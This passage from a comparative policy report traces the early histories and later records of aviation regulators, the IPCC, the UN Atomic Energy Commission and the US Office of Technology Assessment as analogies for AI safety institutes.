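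|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 and 1965 | 26 | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| 1970 and 1975 | 11 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 1980 and 1985 | 8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| 1990–1999 | 34 | 57.6 | 0.59 |
| 2000–2009 | 23 | 77.3 | 0.30 |

The last row includes the four aircraft that hijackers crashed on 11 September 2001. Without them the rate would be about 0.25. Counting accidents works better here than counting deaths, because one crash of a full airliner can account for most of a year's deaths. US airlines had one death in 1980 and 526 in 1985.

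Measuring risk by distance slightly overstates aviation's improvement. Most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, so the rate per mile falls when flights get longer, even if each flight is as risky as before. Barnett therefore prefers to count deaths per passenger boarding. Safety improved on this measure too. Barnett and Mary Higgins put a passenger's chance of dying on a US airline flight at 1 in 2.3 million for 1967–1976 and 1 in 10.6 million for 1977–1986, according to Reason's *Safe Passage* (1990).

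The rest of the world improved as well. Barnett (2020) estimated the worldwide risk at one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017. Even the riskier regions are now safer than the leading countries were a few decades ago, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020).

### How much of this the regulator achieved

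Jet engines fail less often than the large piston engines they replaced, and jets fly above most bad weather. Airlines also had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft, frighten passengers away and raise insurance premiums. Charles Dolan, a Senate investigator in the Cutting inquiry, said that US air transport was five times safer than in 1927 and gave most of the credit to the airlines, which had spent heavily on safety equipment while losing money. The worldwide improvement also suggests that technology helped, since safety improved in countries with much weaker regulators. But the FAA had certified many of the aircraft flown there, so its work affected safety in those countries too.

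Regulation and technology were hard to separate. The CAB twice required airlines to carry flight recorders, in 1941 and 1947, and twice withdrew the rule, first because of wartime shortages and then because nobody could supply a reliable device. A third rule, in 1957, succeeded. The CAB had to wait for a reliable recorder before it could make every airline use one.

Midair collisions are the best test of the regulator's own contribution, because the regulator controls the traffic. In June 1958 the CAA began to reserve certain high-altitude routes for flights directed by controllers, whatever the weather. The new agency made these routes permanent and extended the system, using radar to track aircraft. Later rules required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of approaching traffic. No US airliner was in a fatal midair collision between the late 1980s and January 2025. An airline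 could not have achieved this alone, because it has no control over other operators' aircraft.

The regulator also found a way to learn from mistakes before they caused deaths. In 1975 it and the space agency NASA set up a system that gives certain legal protections to people who report dangerous incidents. The system had received more than 300,000 reports by 2001. Most other changes came after disasters. Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues studied major accidents from 1988 to 2003 and concluded that the resulting reforms were reactive.

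Falling accident rates do not show that the FAA was well run. In August 1981 the government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and special restrictions on flights lasted until 1984, yet the decade that included the strike was much safer than the one before. A federal commission later in the 1980s found that flying had never been safer. It also called the FAA the greatest threat to aviation safety, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Two Cheers for the Aviation Safety Commission*. The foundation favours less regulation and welcomed this conclusion, but both findings could be true, because better aircraft and careful airlines can keep accident rates falling for years even when the regulator is weak.

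### ValuJet and the end of the duty to promote

The FAA kept its dual mandate for 38 years. ValuJet, a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993, grew quickly and had a series of minor accidents. The FAA began a special review of the airline in February 1996. On 11 May, oxygen generators in the cargo hold of a ValuJet aircraft fed an intense fire, and the plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard.

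Officials assured the public that the airline was safe, but five weeks later the FAA grounded it for serious deficiencies. The NTSB eventually blamed the airline, its maintenance contractor and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

In October 1996 Congress made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed references to promotion from its mandate. This was a much smaller change than the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission, because Congress moved no staff to another agency and the FAA kept responsibility for encouraging and developing civil aviation.

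### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The practice was old. The Aeronautics Branch used private doctors to examine pilots from 1927, and in 1940 the regulator began appointing private flight examiners so that its inspectors could check a sample of candidates instead of testing each one. Since 2009 the FAA had gone further with Boeing, letting a whole unit of the company approve designs on its behalf.

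An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about the MCAS software to assess it independently, and that information about it had reached different groups in fragments. In its harsher final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information, that its employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request.

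A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary took a more favourable view in January 2020. It considered delegation an effective part of the system and thought that treating the MAX as a new design would not necessarily have made it safer. Accident rates had fallen for decades under delegation, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace Boeing's. But the agency's conduct after the first crash is hard to defend. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other major regulators had already done so.

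In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for their employers to put undue pressure on them. The episode suggests that deleting the word "promotion" in 1996 had done little about the main problem, which was that the regulator depended on the company for knowledge of the product.

### The record to 2026

The line of US aviation regulators turned 100 in May 2026. No one died on a scheduled US airline in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, although in January of that year a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB faulted Boeing's manufacturing and the FAA's oversight of it. The FAA limited Boeing's production and then, in September 2025, let the company resume issuing some safety certificates for its own new aircraft.

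On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. It was the first major crash of a US airliner since 2009. Within weeks the NTSB, using data the FAA already had, found 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in a little over three years. In January 2026 the board listed the FAA's decisions first among the causes, including its placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The collision involved civil and military traffic sharing airspace, the problem Congress had created the FAA to solve in 1958.

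### ICAO and the European agency

In late 1944 delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for international flying after the war. Britain wanted an international authority with power over routes and fares, while the United States wanted open competition. The delegates left most commercial questions to agreements between governments and created a body with mainly technical work. A provisional organisation began in 1945 and became the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in April 1947, replacing a smaller pre-war commission. The American engineer Edward Warner led the provisional body and then served as the first president of ICAO's council until 1957.

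ICAO sets standards for matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and air traffic control. Governments apply them, and a government that departs from a standard is supposed to notify ICAO. For decades ICAO had no programme for checking whether governments did what they promised. The FAA began its own assessments of foreign governments' oversight in 1992, and ICAO followed with voluntary, confidential ones in 1996. Regular mandatory audits started in 1999, 52 years after ICAO's founding, whereas the IAEA carried out its first inspection five years after its own.

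Worldwide airline deaths, relative to the distance passengers travelled, roughly halved between 1987–1991 and 2002–2006, according to the yearly figures in *Worldwide Airline Fatalities*. The audits probably explain little of this, since the decline began before them. ICAO's common standards probably did more, because pilots could expect familiar procedures when they crossed a border.

Europe moved in the opposite direction, from cooperation between national regulators to a shared agency with legal powers. The regulators began working together in 1970 in what became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which wrote common rules but relied on each country to adopt them. The European Union created the agency in 2002. It opened in 2003, took over the certification of aircraft designs, and worked alongside the JAA until the JAA closed in 2009. Now called the European Union Aviation Safety Agency,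 it grounded the 737 MAX a day before the FAA did and carried out its own review before letting the aircraft return.

### Coding the aviation bodies

The US regulator counts here as one agency from 1926, because each successor took over its predecessor's staff and main duties. Counting each name separately would give five agencies that had closed by 1967, after about eight years on average. Statistical studies of agency survival also have to choose between these two methods. The Air Safety Board and the CAB count as separate agencies that closed. The CAB closed at the end of 1984, after Congress had deregulated the airlines. The provisional organisation and ICAO count as one body. The two European bodies count separately, because the second had legal powers that the first lacked and both existed for several years.

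| | US regulator, 1926–1936 | US regulator after 1936 | ICAO, 1947–1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Three heads; no long vacancy known | Rapid turnover in 1937–1938; one forced out in 1955 | One council president throughout |
| Budget and staff | Cuts in 1933 | Large growth after 1956; 11,000 controllers dismissed in 1981 | No known loss |
| Access | Legal right to inspect; power to summon witnesses from 1934 | No known loss | No inspections |
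| Independence | Part of the Commerce Department throughout | Gained in 1938 and 1958; lost in 1940 and 1967 | No known loss |
| Mandate shift | None | Widening in 1938 and 1958; promotion removed in 1996 | None |
| First public failure | Secrecy over the Rockne crash, 1931; Cutting crash, 1935 | Grand Canyon, 1956; 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | None known |
| Survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authority gained | Stronger rule-making and investigation powers | Control of civil and military airspace | Common standards; mandatory audits only in 1999 |
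| Performance | Safer flying, but poor upkeep of the airways | Very strong on accident rates; serious lapses in oversight | Useful standards; compliance unchecked |

The US regulator counts as turbulent because it lost money and staff in 1933. The hostile Senate inquiry supports that classification, although an inquiry is not itself turbulence. If its history were counted from 1958, the agency would be in the calm group, since its budget grew and its only setback was losing independent status in 1967. ICAO had a calm start and took half a century to begin checking on its members.

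The Air Safety Board was turbulent and short-lived, but nothing in its record suggests that it did its job badly. The early Aeronautics Branch kept its findings from the public, as the US center has done with its assessments since June 2026. The Branch's secrecy lasted about eight years, until a famous man's death and an act of Congress ended it.

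## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: a narrowed mandate and disputed reports

The IPCC publishes reports on what scientists know about climate change, and does not inspect plants or certify aircraft as some technical agencies do. Its reports matter only as far as governments and the public believe them. In 1990, two years after its founding, the panel lost the job of preparing a climate treaty to a separate UN committee. It was then slightly younger than the AI safety institutes are now.

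### How governments approve a report line by line

Three working groups write the panel's main reports. One covers climate science, one covers effects and adaptation, and one covers ways to cut emissions. The authors are volunteers who assess research that others have published. The historian Paul Edwards, one of 234 authors on the latest science report, describes the stages of this process in *Peer Review* (2022).

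IPCC authors write a rough draft and criticise it among themselves. They send a fuller draft to outside experts, and almost anyone with a relevant qualification can review it. Experts and governments then review the next draft. The authors must answer every comment and give a reason for rejecting any. The three reports of the last cycle drew 199,630 comments, and Edwards admits that the volume overwhelmed authors and editors.

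Governments "accept" the full report as a whole, without editing its text. They approve the summary for policymakers, usually about 30 pages, line by line in a meeting with the authors. A delegate can propose different wording, the authors can object that the full report does not support it, and the sentence passes once no government still opposes it. If they cannot agree, the chair can send the passage to a smaller group.

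One such group met in Madrid in November 1995, after Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping the chapter on whether humans were warming the climate. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) includes the climatologist Stephen Schneider's eyewitness account. The Kenyan delegate, a trained scientist, listened to the chapter's authors for several hours and changed his mind. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody to the group. Saudi delegates objected again when the revised text came back, but the Kenyan delegate told the full meeting that he now supported the chapter, and the opposition faded.

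A 1990 IPCC session in Sweden ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at each other at the front of the hall. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) notes that the final wording is often the least that everyone can accept, and suggests replacing consensus with a large majority so that one or two governments cannot hold up a text. But consensus also helps, because a government cannot easily dismiss a finding after approving every word of it.

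### A compromise inside the US government

In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, predicted that the first half of the 21st century would bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had just helped secure a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency and State Department liked the idea, but the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive action. The Energy Department complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach findings.

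The agencies compromised by proposing an assessment run by governments. This gave opponents of a treaty time and its supporters a process that would draw other countries in. According to Hughes, the political scientist Peter Haas sees the panel as an attempt by governments to regain control from scientists.

A body more independent of governments already existed. In 1986 Tolba's programme and two other international organisations had set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with six eminent members. It had no budget and did not have to report to any government, and it last met in 1990. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and a member of the group, became the new panel's first chairman in November 1988.

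### The treaty moves to another committee

At first the panel helped make policy. One of its working groups, led by a State Department official, dealt with responses to climate change, and the UN General Assembly soon asked the panel to suggest elements for a treaty.

The panel's first report, published in 1990, predicted that if emissions continued unchecked, temperatures would rise faster over the next century than they had in the past 10,000 years. By most accounts this helped persuade governments to negotiate, but some of them did not want the panel to run the talks. Brazil and Mexico distrusted the panel because few developing countries took part. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had attended its first session. The two governments also saw climate change as a question of economic development, which they thought a political body should handle.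 The United States eventually supported them, and the UN General Assembly created its own negotiating committee in December 1990.

The panel stayed closely involved in the treaty talks. Bolin addressed every session until the treaty was ready, and the responses group's drafts gave negotiators a starting point for the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which they finished in 1992. That year the panel changed its responses group into a group on economic and social questions and moved the study of ways to cut emissions to the group on impacts. In 1993 it adopted uniform rules for peer review. The responses group had faced no such requirement in the first assessment, because lawyers and negotiators dominated it.

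The split left the negotiators dependent on a body with its own timetable. In 1994 their chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained of a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome," saying that the panel had encouraged the idea of a convention but then declined to supply what the negotiators requested. Officials from the two bodies had already begun to meet regularly in November 1993, at Bolin's suggestion. After the complaint, the panel also introduced short technical papers, which it could prepare in about six months.

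Politics still affected the panel's reports after it gave up work on the treaty. In July 1995 the economics group failed to get its report approved, the first such failure in the panel's history. One chapter had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones.

### The 1996 dispute over Chapter 8

Chapter 8, which Kenya had wanted to drop, caused a much bigger public row. The chapter and the summary both said that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The panel had never before judged human influence more likely than not. The full report appeared in June 1996, weeks before treaty talks in Geneva at which the United States was rumoured to be ready to accept binding targets.

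The Global Climate Coalition (1996), a lobby group for energy companies, accused the chapter's authors of "scientific cleansing". The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made similar charges in his Wall Street Journal article *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996). He wrote that the chapter had been changed to remove expressions of doubt after governments accepted it in Madrid. Seitz called this a corruption of peer review and held the lead author, Benjamin Santer, mainly responsible. He suggested abandoning the panel's process if the panel could not follow its own basic procedures.

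Santer had changed the chapter after Madrid. In a letter to the newspaper, he and 40 colleagues replied that the rules required authors to respond to comments made before and during the meeting. They said that both versions reached the same conclusion and that about a fifth of the chapter still dealt with uncertainties. Bolin and two colleagues added that the US government had asked for the chapters to be kept open until after Madrid. The newspaper left out the 40 colleagues' names and more than half of Bolin's letter. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, reprinted both letters in full.

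Edwards and Schneider conclude that the charge of fraud was false but that the critics had found a real gap. The rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after acceptance, and nobody else had reviewed Santer's final version. Schneider had signed the letter defending Santer, so this concession is more credible than the rest of the article. No government took up the accusation. In 1999 the panel closed part of the gap by adding review editors, senior scientists who check how chapter authors deal with comments.

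### A lost election and a wrong date

Bolin's successor, the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson, lost the chair in April 2002. A year earlier the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won by 76 votes to 49. Many developing countries also wanted a chair from the developing world, so American pressure was probably not the only cause. If the aim was to soften the panel's findings, the change of chair did not achieve it. In its next report, in 2007, the panel expressed more confidence that humans were causing the warming than it had under Watson.

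The 2007 report also contained the panel's best-known error. Its volume on impacts said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which is far too soon for so much ice to melt. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The panel expressed regret in January 2010, two months after someone published emails hacked from climate scientists at a British university. Hicks and Ward call the mistake "small but significant".

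The UN secretary-general and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council found the panel's peer review essentially sound. But experts had questioned the glacier passage before publication, and the authors had not dealt with their comments properly, a failure the review editors were supposed to prevent.

The council recommended giving review editors more authority, flagging sources from outside scientific journals, adopting a conflict-of-interest policy, and creating an executive committee to act between sessions. It also recommended limiting chairs to one term. The panel adopted most of these changes over the next two years. Pachauri, already in his second term, stayed until 2015.

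### American withdrawal and a budget crisis

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from both the panel and the climate convention. The Federal Register published his memorandum as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The panel has no formal exit procedure, so a country leaves when it stops attending, nominating authors and paying.

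The United States had already begun to withdraw from the panel. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal reports that in March 2025 the country missed a session for the first time since 1988. It also paid nothing that year, after providing about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. American scientists still take part through other channels, and 55 authors of the next reports work at US institutions.

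In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, the remaining governments failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next three reports. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting, one camp wants all three in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the case for delay, which is that the faster schedule would leave authors less than three years and tie scientific work to a political deadline.

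The October meeting also failed to settle the budget. Governments did not agree on a 2027 budget until 4 December, less than a month before the old one expired, and they put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 required a decision by the end of 2026. At least one report will therefore probably miss the stocktake.

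### How accurate the projections were

In *Assessment of the first consensus prediction on climate change* (2013), David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked the panel's 1990 forecast at its halfway point. The panel's best estimate had been 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030, with a range of 0.7°C to 1.5°C. Spread evenly, that meant 0.55°C by 2010, with a range of 0.35°C to 0.75°C. The world had warmed by 0.35°C to 0.39°C, depending on the dataset.

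Frame and Stone judged the forecast accurate after allowing for natural variation in temperature, which is a little generous because the result fell at the bottom of the range. Still, the forecasters could not have known about the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet for a couple of years, or about the collapse of Soviet industry. These omissions mattered little over twenty years because greenhouse gases had such a large effect.

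A broader test, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020), compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the panel's first four reports, with the temperatures later observed. Ten were consistent with those temperatures.

A projection can fail because the model gets the climate wrong or because its users guess wrong about future emissions, and only the first is a failure of climate science. The team therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra trapped heat. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The 1990 report's warming projection was too high mostly because it was based on higher greenhouse gas emissions than actually occurred.

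Most of the credit belongs to the modelling groups. The panel's contribution was to choose among their results and summarise them fairly under conflicting pressure from governments and lobbyists, and it did this well on global temperature. Its record on impacts is weaker. Agrawala found that the early reports on impacts and responses were more uncertain and explained that uncertainty poorly. The glacier error also came from this part of the panel's work.

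### Treaties and emissions

Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations until 1993, told Agrawala that the 1992 convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. Ripert had also chaired one of the panel's committees, so he was partly an insider. In July 1996, a month after Seitz's article, the American negotiator Tim Wirth quoted the panel's new report at length when he announced that the United States would support binding targets. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* credits later reports with driving governments towards the 2015 Paris Agreement.

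The world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1990 and about 38 billion in 2025. Emissions might have risen further without the treaties, but nobody can measure the panel's share of that difference. In his history of the panel, *A history of the science and politics of climate change*, Bolin regrets how slowly the world began to address the problem. The UN climate summit of November 2026 ended without a final joint decision, as Matiashe (2026) reports in *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces*.

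Governments created the panel to inform them, and it has done that well. It looks much less successful when judged by emissions, but any adviser would look that way if governments were free to ignore its advice.

### Did losing the treaty protect the panel?

The panel's managers told Agrawala that avoiding policy recommendations was the only way to preserve its scientific credibility, and the events of 1996 support their view. One critic at the time accused the panel of providing "scientific cover for political action". That accusation would have been much harder to answer if the panel had still been drafting limits on emissions, because Chapter 8 would have strengthened the case for the panel's own proposals.

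But losing the treaty role cannot have created the panel's authority, because the science group's 1990 summary, written while the panel still had that role, was already highly influential. Bolin's reputation, stricter peer review and temperatures that roughly followed the forecasts all helped afterwards.

Independence from governments was not enough to give a scientific body influence either. Haas and a co-author have argued that science has more influence the more independent it is from policy. *Origin and Design* contrasts this view with the choice of an intergovernmental panel. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases was more independent than the panel, but few governments knew what it was doing. The panel gave up its role in the negotiations but kept governments involved in its reports, which gave them a reason to read them. That involvement also allowed treaty politics to return, as the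 dispute over the stocktake shows.

Narrowing the mandate probably helped the panel on balance. It took away the task many governments did not trust the panel to perform and left the one it did best. This was partly luck, because Brazil and Mexico wanted to move the talks to a body they trusted more, not to protect the panel's science. The panel also kept its budget, staff and access to the negotiators.

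### Coding the IPCC

| | 1988–1998 | After 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | One chairman for nine years, then an orderly succession | Watson voted out in 2002; Pachauri resigned in 2015 |
| Budget and staff | Very small; no known loss | US funding cut in 2017 and absent in 2025; budget crisis in 2026 |
| Access | Relies on published research | Relies on published research |
| Independence | Governments approve summaries; no known loss | No known loss |
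| Mandate shift | Narrowing in 1990 | None |
| First public failure | Chapter 8 dispute, 1996, over a gap in the rules | Glacier error, 2010 |
| Survival | Yes | Yes |
| Authority gained | Countries report emissions using methods it helped develop | Reports feed into reviews under the Paris Agreement |
| Performance | Good on global temperature; weaker on impacts and responses | Strong overall, with one serious error; next reports delayed |

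The panel belongs in the calm group. It lost no leader, money, staff or independence in its first decade, and Seitz, who suggested abandoning the process, had no power to end it. The panel never controlled the treaty negotiations, and governments had always been free to move them, though someone who counted the treaty role as part of the panel's independence could classify it as turbulent. The most serious threats to the panel came much later, from the loss of American funding and the deadlock of 2026.

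Only part of an AI safety institute's work resembles the panel's assessments. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and its letter to the prime minister both summarise technical evidence for decision-makers, so the panel's record on accuracy and influence is relevant to them. Testing models is closer to inspection, because an institute needs a company's cooperation to produce its own evidence. Even the trends report rests on the institute's own tests, which outsiders cannot fully repeat, whereas anyone can look up the papers that the panel cites. An institute also answers to one government, which can stop it from publishing, as happened to the US center in June 2026. The United States could withdraw its money and delegates from the panel, but it could not stop the panel from publishing its reports.

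## Technical bodies that failed or were closed

People compare AI safety institutes with the IAEA, the NRC, the FAA and the IPCC because these bodies are famous, and they are famous partly because they lasted. Three of the four count as turbulent in their first decade (if the FAA's history starts in 1926), and all four still exist. Their survival doesn't show that a rough start does no lasting harm, because people would still choose their examples from the surviving agencies even if rough starts had caused half of all technical agencies to close.

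Survivorship bias affects the records too. Much of what we know about the early quarrels at the IAEA, the NRC and the FAA comes from the agencies' own historians and former staff. A closed agency rarely pays anyone to write its history, so its early troubles may go unrecorded, or later writers who know it closed may exaggerate them.

The five bodies that follow had similar jobs, and four of them no longer exist.

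### The UN Atomic Energy Commission

The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, in its first resolution, to find a way of controlling atomic energy. The resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, required the commission to report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

That June the American representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license or inspect the rest. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to keep the veto, ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each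 plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first.

In December ten of the twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice blocked it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments valued the talks mainly as propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined" because the two sides distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world.

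TIME reported that in spring 1948 Britain, France and the United States recommended suspending the negotiations, which they said served "no useful purpose". In November the UN General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan, regretted the "impasse" and asked the commission to resume work (*Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission*, 1948). The commission was inactive after July 1949. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved it and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission with much the same members and rules, according to the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*. Several years later the IAEA took up the narrower job of inspecting peaceful nuclear work.

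The commission had hardly any staff or money to lose, but it counts as turbulent because three of its most powerful members tried to suspend its work in its third year. A more informative sign was that it could achieve nothing without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union also opposed the IAEA's safeguards until 1963, but other members of the IAEA's board could outvote it, and the agency had other work to do in the meantime.

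### The International Commission for Air Navigation

The Paris Convention of 1919 provided for ICAO's predecessor, the International Commission for Air Navigation, which began work in 1922 with a small permanent office in Paris. Albert Roper of France ran the office throughout. The commission maintained common rules on airworthiness, pilot licences, signals and maps, and could change them by a three-quarters majority that bound every member. Formally, this was a stronger power than ICAO has, since a government can opt out of an ICAO standard by giving notice.

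The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, and Germany and the Soviet Union never joined. In 1928 the United States signed a separate agreement with Latin American countries. The 1944 Chicago treaty required its members to leave the Paris Convention, and ICAO replaced the commission in 1947. Roper became ICAO's first secretary general.

The commission's early record looks much like ICAO's, with a long-serving leader and no known loss of money or staff. The main difference is that the United States belonged to ICAO from the start. The commission counts as calm because the powers missing from it were already outside when it opened, whereas the IAEA's main sponsor turned to a rival after the agency opened. Readers who find that distinction too fine could move the commission to the turbulent group.

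### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the closest of these bodies to an AI safety institute. It was a small group of experts who studied new technology for Congress and had no power to regulate. Congress created it in 1972, mainly to get technical advice that did not come from the White House. Some supporters also wanted early warning of technology's harmful side effects.

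Republicans were doubtful from the beginning. House Democrats voted 180 to 39 for the bill, while Republicans split, with 76 for and 79 against, according to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995). A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, chose the director and approved the studies.

The office opened in early 1974 under Emilio Daddario, the former congressman who had first proposed it. Harold Brown, who chaired its outside advisory council, resigned in 1975. Kunkle attributes the resignation to the board's refusal to give the council a real part in choosing topics. In 1976, a House commission reported that the office was falling "substantially short" of expectations.

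*Science and Congress*, in The New Atlantis, describes how some board members had also placed their own aides on the staff. In May 1977 Daddario suddenly resigned. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had turned it into a "one-man operation". Press reports said Kennedy had forced Daddario out to make room for an aide. Kennedy denied trying to take over the office, and Daddario denied being forced out.

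The next director, former Republican governor of Delaware Russell Peterson, stopped board members from placing their aides in the office, even though one senator threatened to halve its budget. He then consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up his own list of research priorities. Senator Orrin Hatch objected to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception, and Peterson left in early 1979 after less than 18 months.

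Accounts of Peterson differ, partly because they describe different decisions. The New Atlantis credits him with giving the office the independence it badly needed, while Kunkle says his bid for autonomy nearly got it abolished. Taking control of hiring made the office more credible, but setting its own agenda threatened the people who funded it.

### Fifteen good years, then closure

John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the Office of Technology Assessment from 1979 to 1993, gave Congress back control of the agenda. Committees chose most of the topics, and a request needed the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. Reports set out several options without recommending one. The office's mandate narrowed to mostly answering questions from Congress, and it did little of the early warning its founders had imagined.

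The office worked well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 publications over the office's life. One, from 1983, found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress restricted the practice. Senator Chuck Grassley said that another study, of computer purchases for the Social Security system, had saved $368 million. Grassley was on the office's board and was trying to keep it open, so the figure may be too high. If it is right, the savings would have funded the office for 17 years at its largest annual budget, $21.3 million.

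The worst dispute of the Gibbons years concerned President Ronald Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. In 1984 a physicist on contract to the office wrote that the chance of it working as advertised was too remote to be a basis for policy. The office prepared two later reports more carefully, and they were also pessimistic. Democrats in Congress used the last one to argue for cutting the programme, and many Republicans concluded that the office was biased.

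In November 1994 Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won control of both houses for the first time in four decades. The Office of Technology Assessment accounted for about 1 percent of that spending. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020) argues that the new leaders wanted to eliminate a whole agency to give themselves the moral authority for larger cuts elsewhere, and that this one was the easiest to close. A witness from the conservative Heritage Foundation told a House committee that the office did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies, but he still urged Congress to abolish it.

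The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had Republican defenders, including Chuck Grassley and Ted Stevens, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it a luxury. Critics said its reports took too long, typically 18 to 24 months, and duplicated other agencies' work. The House voted to transfer the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that this would harm the research service. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication *The OTA Legacy*.

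The troubles of the 1970s probably did not cause the closure. The New Atlantis reports that a few Republicans still remembered the Kennedy affair, but that resentment over missile defence was more common. Graves and Schuman think the symbolism of the cut mattered far more than either the missile reports or the suspicion of bias.

Gibbons solved the office's early troubles by making it neutral, which may have done more harm than the troubles did directly. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that neutrality left the office with few enemies but no constituency. The office worked mainly for committee chairs, so the many members first elected in 1992 and 1994 barely knew it. The essay suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. That seems unlikely, since the party most inclined to support it had just lost the election.

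The office lost two directors in five years, and in that respect it had a worse start than any of the four famous bodies. By 1990 it had recovered and had stable leadership, a growing budget and a good reputation, but Congress closed it in 1995.

The statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, but Congress no longer funds the office. GAO, Congress's audit office, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA still counts as closed here because no successor was ready when it lost its funding, and the work largely lapsed for several years.

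### The Minerals Management Service

Unlike OTA, which did good work after a bad start, the Minerals Management Service had a calm start but failed at its most important task. The Interior Department created it in 1982 to better collect payments from companies that extracted oil, gas and minerals from federal land and waters. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, the head of a watchdog group recalls that this work had previously been "buried" inside the US Geological Survey. The agency also leased seabed to oil companies and oversaw the safety of their offshore rigs.

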